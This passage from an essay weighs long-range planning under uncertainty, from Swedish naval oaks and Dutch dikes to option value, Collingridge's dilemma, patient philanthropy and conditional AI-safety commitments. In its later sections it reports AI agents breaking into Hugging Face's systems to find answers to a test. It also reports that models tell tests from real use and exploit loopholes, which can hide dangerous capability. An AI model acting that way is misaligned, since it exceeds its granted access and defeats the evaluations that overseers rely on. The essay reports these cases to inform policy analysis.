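Around 1830 the Swedish state began planting oaks on Visingsö, an island in Lake Vättern, to provide the navy with timber for warships when the trees matured in the following century. The trees grew as planned, and in the 1970s, as the story is usually told, foresters informed the navy that its oaks were ready. But the plan needed naval technology to stay the same for well over a century, and navies had begun to build armoured iron ships by the 1860s, within about 35 years of the first planting. The plan failed at its purpose, though Sweden still has the forest because oak has many other uses.

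The economist William Stanley Jevons made a gloomier forecast in *The Coal Question* (1865). Britain had mined about 84 million tons of coal in 1861, and its output was growing by about 3.5% a year. A century of such growth would have brought it to

84 × 1.035¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2,600 million tons

in 1961. Jevons thought this was impossible. Miners would have to dig deeper, coal would become more expensive, and Britain would lose its industrial lead to countries with more of it, above all the United States.

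Growth did stop. British output peaked at 287 million tons in 1913, and the United States had overtaken Britain as a coal producer by about 1900. However, Jevons was wrong about what would replace coal. He considered petroleum but thought the supply was too small. Britain still had plenty of coal underground when it closed its last deep mine in 2015.

His main advice was that Britain should pay off its national debt while it was rich, and William Gladstone, then in charge of the country's finances, used the argument in his 1866 budget. Lower debt would have been useful whether or not the coal ran out, so this advice depended much less on the forecast than the planting of the Swedish oaks did. It is unclear whether it had much lasting effect, because the First World War raised the debt more than tenfold, making any earlier savings small by comparison.

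A Dutch plan for flood protection has fared better, and it didn't require anyone to predict a particular event. In 1953 a storm broke through the sea dikes and killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. The government appointed a commission, which recommended closing off several estuaries and raising the dikes. For the most densely populated part of the coast, the commission chose a height that it expected the sea to exceed only once in 10,000 years on average. It based this estimate on a much shorter record of water levels. Builders finished the main works in 1997, and the sea hasn't caused a comparable disaster since 1953.

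That success is very weak evidence that the estimate was right. If the sea exceeds that height once in 1,000 years, there was still a 93% chance (0.999⁷⁰) that it wouldn't do so in 70 years. The defences only needed to be high enough for the storms that came. Their design also changed after fishermen and environmentalists protested against a solid dam across the Eastern Scheldt estuary, and engineers instead built a barrier with gates that close only in dangerous storms.

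Dutch flood defence has lasted much longer than any single plan for it. Local water boards have maintained dikes since the thirteenth century, and each generation has repaired or replaced what it inherited. Unlike a forgotten law, flood defence lasts only if people keep paying attention to it. It is also hard to say how much any one generation changed, since the next would probably have built dikes anyway.

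Governments protected the ozone layer even though scientists' forecasts kept changing. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Over the next decade, the US National Academy of Sciences' estimates of the eventual loss rose from about 7% to more than 16%, then fell to between 2% and 4%. No model had predicted the hole over Antarctica that British scientists reported in 1985.

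The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries only to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the end of the century. It also provided for regular scientific reviews, and within five years governments had agreed to phase out nearly all production in rich countries by 1996. Scientists now expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. Governments had to know which chemicals did the damage, but they didn't need an accurate estimate of how much. They also didn't foresee every effect of the treaty. Some replacement chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty to cut those too.

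Success is harder to judge when a warning may have helped prevent what it predicted. In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 unless efforts to stop their spread succeeded. Governments signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and today nine countries have nuclear weapons. The treaty may have kept the number low, or the cost of the weapons and the protection of allies might have done so without it. Kennedy's forecast was conditional, so he wasn't necessarily wrong.

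These cases can show how long-range plans succeed or fail, but not how often. People retell the oak story because it's funny and remember the dikes because they are still there. Hardly anyone remembers a fifty-year plan that a ministry dropped after three years. If governments had made 1,000 long-range plans and 100 had succeeded, historians who remembered half of the successes but only 5% of the failures would know of 50 successes and 45 failures. They would conclude that about half of such plans work, when only a tenth did. Freitas-Groff avoided this problem by starting from a list of votes that included defeated proposals. A fair study of long-range planning would need a similar list, such as every plan that several governments adopted in 1900, and would have to find out what happened to each.

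### From centuries to millennia

Freitas-Groff's figures can support very different conclusions about longer periods. If 40% of a vote's effect survived each century, about 0.01% would be left after a thousand years. That loss of about 0.9% a year is close to the highest rate of nullifying events in Tarsney's table, and at that rate his grant is worth almost nothing. But Freitas-Groff found that the effect faded more slowly after the first few decades. If it lost only 0.1% a year after the first century, about 16% would remain after a thousand years. Even then, only about 0.002% would remain after 10,000 years, so an effect that lasts a million years would have to fade far more slowly still.

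Persistence studies don't narrow this range much. Voth reports that incomes in 1500 explain about 20% of the differences between countries' incomes in 1998. Some of that may come from lasting geographical advantages, and countries such as South Korea have gone from poverty to wealth within two generations. He also finds it puzzling that one study links technology in 1000 BC to incomes today, because the same technology is a poor predictor of how advanced countries were at the time of Christ or in 1500. The 2023 review treats it as an open question whether such effects usually fade, stay the same or grow.

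Some changes last for thousands of years without anyone maintaining them. The Māori's ancestors hunted the moa, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand, to extinction about 600 years ago, and nothing suggests the birds would ever have returned. Human extinction would probably be at least as permanent. The effect of preventing it may not last, because people who survive one danger can still die in the next. How long laws and institutions have lasted is therefore poor evidence about how long extinction would last, but it is relevant to whether today's safeguards will still protect anyone in a few hundred years. The Dutch have kept their dikes standing for about that long by rebuilding them.

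## Whether to act early or wait for evidence

The Dutch strengthened their coast only after the flood of 1953 had killed about 1,800 people and shown that the old dikes were too low. If the government had acted in the 1930s, it would have spent a great deal of money preparing for a storm that might not have come for another century. People preparing for advanced AI face a similar choice, but they don't know how soon the danger might come or whether a first disaster would leave them time to respond.

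### What waiting is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting has a calculable value. Someone making a decision they can't undo should count the chance to learn more as a benefit of delay. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains this with the example of a government choosing whether to keep a forest or clear it for farming.

Suppose there are two periods. If the government clears the forest now, the crops are worth 30 units in the first period and 80 in the second. If it keeps the forest, the trees are worth 10 in the first period. In the second, they are worth 160 if they contain valuable genetic material and 20 if they don't. The two possibilities are equally likely, and biologists will know which is true by the start of the second period.

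- Clear now: 30 + 80 = 110
- Keep the forest for good: 10 + ½ × 160 + ½ × 20 = 100
- Wait, then decide: 10 + ½ × 160 + ½ × 80 = 130

A government that compares only clearing and keeping will clear the forest. If it waits instead, it can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it otherwise, which makes the government 20 units better off on average. This calculation uses only expected values, so the government doesn't have to dislike risk to prefer waiting.

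The gain from waiting depends entirely on learning. If the biologists knew no more in the second period than in the first, waiting would be worth at most 100, and the government should clear the forest at once. If their survey is right with probability *q*, waiting is worth 60 + 70*q*, so it beats clearing only if the survey is right more than about 71% of the time. Longtermists can therefore expect less from waiting than ordinary planners can, because in a few more years people may learn how fast AI is improving, but they won't learn how a law passed today will affect the year 5000.

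Few researchers have measured how much the value of waiting matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which it mattered much less than the ordinary difficulty of putting a price on a forest. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, respondents valued the chance to learn more for a year at over three-quarters of what the cleaner water was worth to them.

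### When delay is the step nobody can undo

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, described a case where doing nothing, rather than acting, is the irreversible choice. Sewage feeds algae in a lake, and beyond a certain point the trout may never come back, even if the pollution stops.

Suppose a healthy lake will be worth 100 units in the second period, and treating the sewage costs 20 in each period. There is a 30% chance that the lake is fragile, in which case it will die unless the town treats the sewage in both periods. If the lake is not fragile, the sewage does no harm. By the second period, scientists will know whether the lake is fragile.

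- Treat the sewage in both periods: 100 − 40 = 60
- Wait for the evidence: 0.7 × 100 = 70
- Treat now, then decide: −20 + 0.3 × (100 − 20) + 0.7 × 100 = 74

This time the prospect of learning favours acting now, because the town can switch off the treatment plant if the lake turns out to be sturdy but can't bring back a dead lake. Treating the sewage now is best if the chance that the lake is fragile is above 25%. Someone who ignored the prospect of learning would act only if that chance were at least 40%.

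Fisher and Hanemann assume that people learn equally fast whatever they choose. That is reasonable for a lake, which scientists can study from the shore, but less so for AI. Much of the evidence about AI's dangers comes from building and using it, so a country that pauses development may also learn more slowly.

The OECD points out that climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility. Governments can't recover the money they spend on cutting emissions, and they can't undo the warming if they delay. AI policy also involves both, so irreversibility can favour either acting early or waiting, depending on which mistakes people could later correct.

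### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can steer a technology most easily when they know least about it. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his best-known statement of the problem: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, he argued, change is slow and expensive.

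Collingridge's main example, as Croy (1996) describes it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the smog or the lead in petrol. Later generations could see the harm, but by then other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing many of them too.

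Following Popper, Collingridge thought people could not escape the dilemma through better forecasts. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and can undo its effects at little cost. The sewage plant is an example.

Croy objects that this advice needs the foresight Collingridge rejected. Keeping the ability to change course costs money, and a planner can't tell how much to spend without some idea of how often and how badly she will be wrong. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes, because nobody knew that monitoring would be necessary. Croy would rather people develop several versions of a new technology and make sure that some are easy to correct. He also thinks few technologies are as new as the car was in 1908. By 1990, people could predict much more about the effects of electric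 cars.

The objection succeeds against someone who claims to know nothing. But a planner needs less foresight to follow Collingridge's advice than to forecast when a technology will arrive, because she mainly has to judge which mistakes would be permanent. She can sometimes do that without knowing whether anyone will make them.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the current version of this problem as an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The experts think AI progress could stall, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically by 2030.

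Collingridge worried about technologies that become entrenched over decades, but the evidence dilemma could become acute much faster. The first edition, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), warned that if capabilities advanced suddenly, waiting could "even make mitigation impossible". *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that in complex systems, where one failure can set off others, an early measure based on poor information may prevent harm that a later, better-informed one can't.

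The worry about entrenchment is realistic too. Most of the narrowly passed laws in Freitas-Groff's study lasted a century, and a badly designed AI law could last as long.

Whether acting early or waiting is riskier depends on the action. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can never recall them, so postponing publication keeps its options open. But postponing the training of AI inspectors closes an option, because a government that doesn't start this year can't have inspectors with five years' experience in 2031.

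Events in 2026 showed how quickly evidence can arrive. The February report judged that current AI systems weren't capable enough to escape human control. In July, AI agents, including some from OpenAI, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to a test that OpenAI had set them. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, Bengio said in September that three conditions for losing control had come together outside the laboratory: a goal that people didn't intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it.

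People did stop the attack, so anyone who had waited for evidence got five months of it and could still act. But the next warning may not be as mild. In its *Preliminary Report*, published by the United Nations that July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that clear evidence may come too late to act on.

Waiting may have a political benefit that the forest example leaves out. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said in February that he becomes more optimistic about countries working together as evidence of danger builds up. An agreement that is impossible today might become possible after a frightening incident, if someone has worked out the details in advance.

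### Preparing now

Early preparations may be the only ones anyone has time to make if AI progress is fast, but some of them will go out of date before anyone needs them if it is slow. That loss is smaller when the preparations are easy to reverse.

Limited releases are an example of a measure that can be reversed and that loses the country very little if progress turns out to be slow. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners", because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. The public got it on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models. Like the sewage plant, a limited release produces information while it prevents some harm, and the government can end it once it has that information.

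Some measures are harder to undo than others, such as a permanent licensing agency or a ban that leads companies to move abroad. A government that expects to regret some of its early decisions should start with measures it can reverse. It can still justify permanent measures, but only if the evidence is better or the danger is greater.

### Saving for later

Someone who wants to do as much good as possible might invest her money and spend it when she knows more. The economist Philip Trammell has defended this strategy, called patient philanthropy, since about 2020. Most people would rather have money now than later, so borrowers have to pay interest to anyone willing to wait. A donor who cares as much about people in a hundred years as about people today can collect that interest and use it to help more people.

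If $1 is invested at 5% a year above inflation, it grows to about $131 in a century. If the cost of saving a life rises by 3% a year as poor countries grow richer, that $131 will save only about seven times as many lives as $1 would today. A government could also seize the fund, managers could lose it, or successors could stop caring about its purpose. If these risks add up to 2% a year, the fund has only about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of surviving the century, and the expected number of lives saved falls slightly below what the donor could have saved by giving immediately.

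When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young tradesmen at 5% interest. The cities could spend part of the money after 100 years and the rest after 200. By 1990, Boston's fund held about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. Both funds had survived for 200 years but had grown more slowly than he had hoped. They are also a poor guide to how many such funds disappear, because there are only two of them and their founder was famous.

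Saving works well if AI progress is slow, because the donor will have more money and will know which dangers are real. If progress is fast, she may still have the money in the bank when the chance to use it has gone. With Ord's timeline, which gives a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within about five years and a 50% chance by 2038, the calculation is close:

| When she spends $100 | Value of the fund | Chance that she is in time | Expected useful spending |
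|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $100 | 100% | $100 |
| In 5 years | $128 | 80% | $102 |
| In 12 years | $180 | 50% | $90 |

On these figures, she loses nothing by waiting five years and a tenth of the value by waiting twelve. In the table, money takes effect as soon as she spends it, which is unrealistic for research or training and makes waiting look better than it is. A dollar in the table also does the same amount of good whenever she spends it. If others will put much more money into AI safety later, her dollar would do more good now.

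A donor who cares about AI safety could invest in AI companies, whose shares might rise most if progress is fast. She would then have more money when AI safety is most urgent, but she couldn't go back and fund work in the years she had waited. Trammell's argument for waiting is stronger for causes without a deadline, and he accepts that a patient donor should spend when an unusually good opportunity arises.

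### Committing in advance

A company or government can also decide now what it will do if a stated condition is met, as flood planners do when they set a trigger point for raising a wall. An AI company might promise that if tests show a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, it will tighten security, restrict access and monitor how people use the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing such risks in 2025.

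Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 can agree on such a promise. It places little burden on the company for decades if progress is slow, but if progress is fast, it works only when the condition shows up early enough for the company to respond.

The capability level that should trigger work on safeguards depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose AI becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a human expert 64 hours. A company needs 12 months to build its safeguards and tests its models every four months. A model could pass the trigger just after a test, so the company must set the trigger at the level AI reaches 16 months before it becomes dangerous.

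| Time for task length to double | Doublings in 16 months | Task length at which to act |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2 | 16 hours |
| 4 months | 4 | 4 hours |
| 2 months | 8 | 15 minutes |

By May 2026 the best AI system could already complete programming tasks of about three hours, so if that length doubled every two months, the company would have missed the trigger. The company can deal with fast progress by building the safeguards in advance. If it then needed only a month to switch them on and tested its models every month, it could wait until AI completed 32-hour tasks, even at the fastest speed in the table. Conditional commitments therefore depend on someone preparing before the condition is met.

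Companies also have to be able to measure the condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous model could score below the trigger. In 2025, several developers partly allowed for poor measurement by adding safeguards when they couldn't rule out that a model had become dangerous, instead of waiting for proof. This produces more false alarms, but it makes companies more cautious when testing fails.

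Commitments can fail even when the test works. Few companies' policies set numerical limits on risk, as the rules for aircraft and nuclear plants do. The version of Anthropic's policy that the experts reviewed had not yet defined its higher danger levels. Companies mostly judge their own compliance, and there are no standard outside audits. According to one study, AI companies kept some of their earlier voluntary promises and not others. A promise is also hardest to keep when it applies, because a company that has just built a powerful model has the most to gain from releasing it and may have rivals who never made the promise.

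The condition may also apply to the wrong event. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, and one of the models involved had not been released. A promise about what a company will do before releasing a model couldn't have prevented that. Laws can make companies' promises harder to ignore, and California and the European Union now require companies to disclose some of their safety practices. But a law that only set conditions for public release wouldn't cover internal testing either.

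### Ord's portfolio

In his essay for Forethought, Ord recommends combining several of these approaches. He says people should put more effort into the possibility that AI arrives soon than its probability alone would justify, because society would be least prepared then. He thinks governments and universities do far too little of this, but that people who already work on AI safety may be doing too much. He admits that this is hard to tell because nobody can see all the work in progress.

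Ord wants some people to keep working on projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. A book still has 80% of its expected value after allowing for the one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first. Ord once worried that there might not be time for *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's future, but he is glad he wrote it. He also helped start Giving What We Can in 2009. It now has more than 10,000 members, who promise part of their income to charity.

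The 80% figure leaves out that fewer people work directly on AI safety now than will later, so each person can achieve more now. Ord thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Suppose work that takes effect now does twice as much good as it would in five years, when the field is more crowded. A five-year project is then worth choosing only if it is at least 2.5 times as good as a quick one (2 ÷ 0.8), before adjusting for crowding and the 80% figure. Ord thinks some projects pass that test easily, since a new organisation or research field can keep growing for decades.

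Ord's examples are all successes, however. For every research field that grew from one person's idea, there may be many ideas that never attracted anyone. A fair estimate of a five-year project's value would include these failures, and they could easily matter more than the 20% he subtracts for the chance that AI arrives first.

### If nobody can trust the probabilities

All these calculations need probabilities. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can base a probability on similar past cases, and an astronomer can base the chance of an asteroid impact on a tested theory. People who forecast human extinction from AI have neither, so they have to use their own judgement, and nobody can check how good that judgement is for an event that has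 never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that governments should aim for resilience, helping society withstand and recover from harm, whatever form it takes. It recommends measures such as better computer security, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It also warns that limiting who can build powerful AI would concentrate it in a few companies and make society more fragile.

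People who prefer to build resilience and wait for evidence are right that estimates of AI risk are unreliable. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. So far, the participants' accuracy on short-range questions hasn't helped show which estimate is better. Resilience is also useful in many possible futures, like the plans that specialists in deep uncertainty recommend.

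Karnofsky had already answered a similar demand in *AI Timelines* (2021), that people should wait for a large field of experts to agree before acting on forecasts about AI. He replied that there might not be time. He added that if people ignored every idea experts hadn't yet agreed on, it was hard to see how a true one could ever win acceptance. Experts still disagree. If Ord's median of 2038 is right, anyone who has waited since 2021 has used up five of the 17 years available.

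Resilience helps only with harm that people can recover from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as important because other measures will probably fail to prevent some incidents. Better security might have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but recovery planning can't help after extinction. A government that relies on resilience alone is assuming that the chance of such a disaster is too low to matter, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports that assumption no better than it supports a high estimate.

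Unreliable estimates also matter more for some policies than for others. With eight billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and the experts' 3% chance to about 240 million. If $1 billion of safety research removed a thousandth of the risk, it would cost about $33,000 per life saved on the superforecasters' estimate and $4,200 on the experts'. American regulators routinely accept costs of several million dollars per life saved, so the research would be worth funding on either estimate.

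Suppose that restrictions on AI would cost the world $1 trillion a year for ten years and remove a tenth of the danger. They would cost about $3.3 million per life saved on the superforecasters' estimate and $420,000 on the experts'. If governments would pay up to $1 million per life, the restrictions are worth their cost only on the experts' estimate. The share of the danger that each policy removes is also a guess, and probably a worse one than the chance of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger against expensive restrictions than against research.
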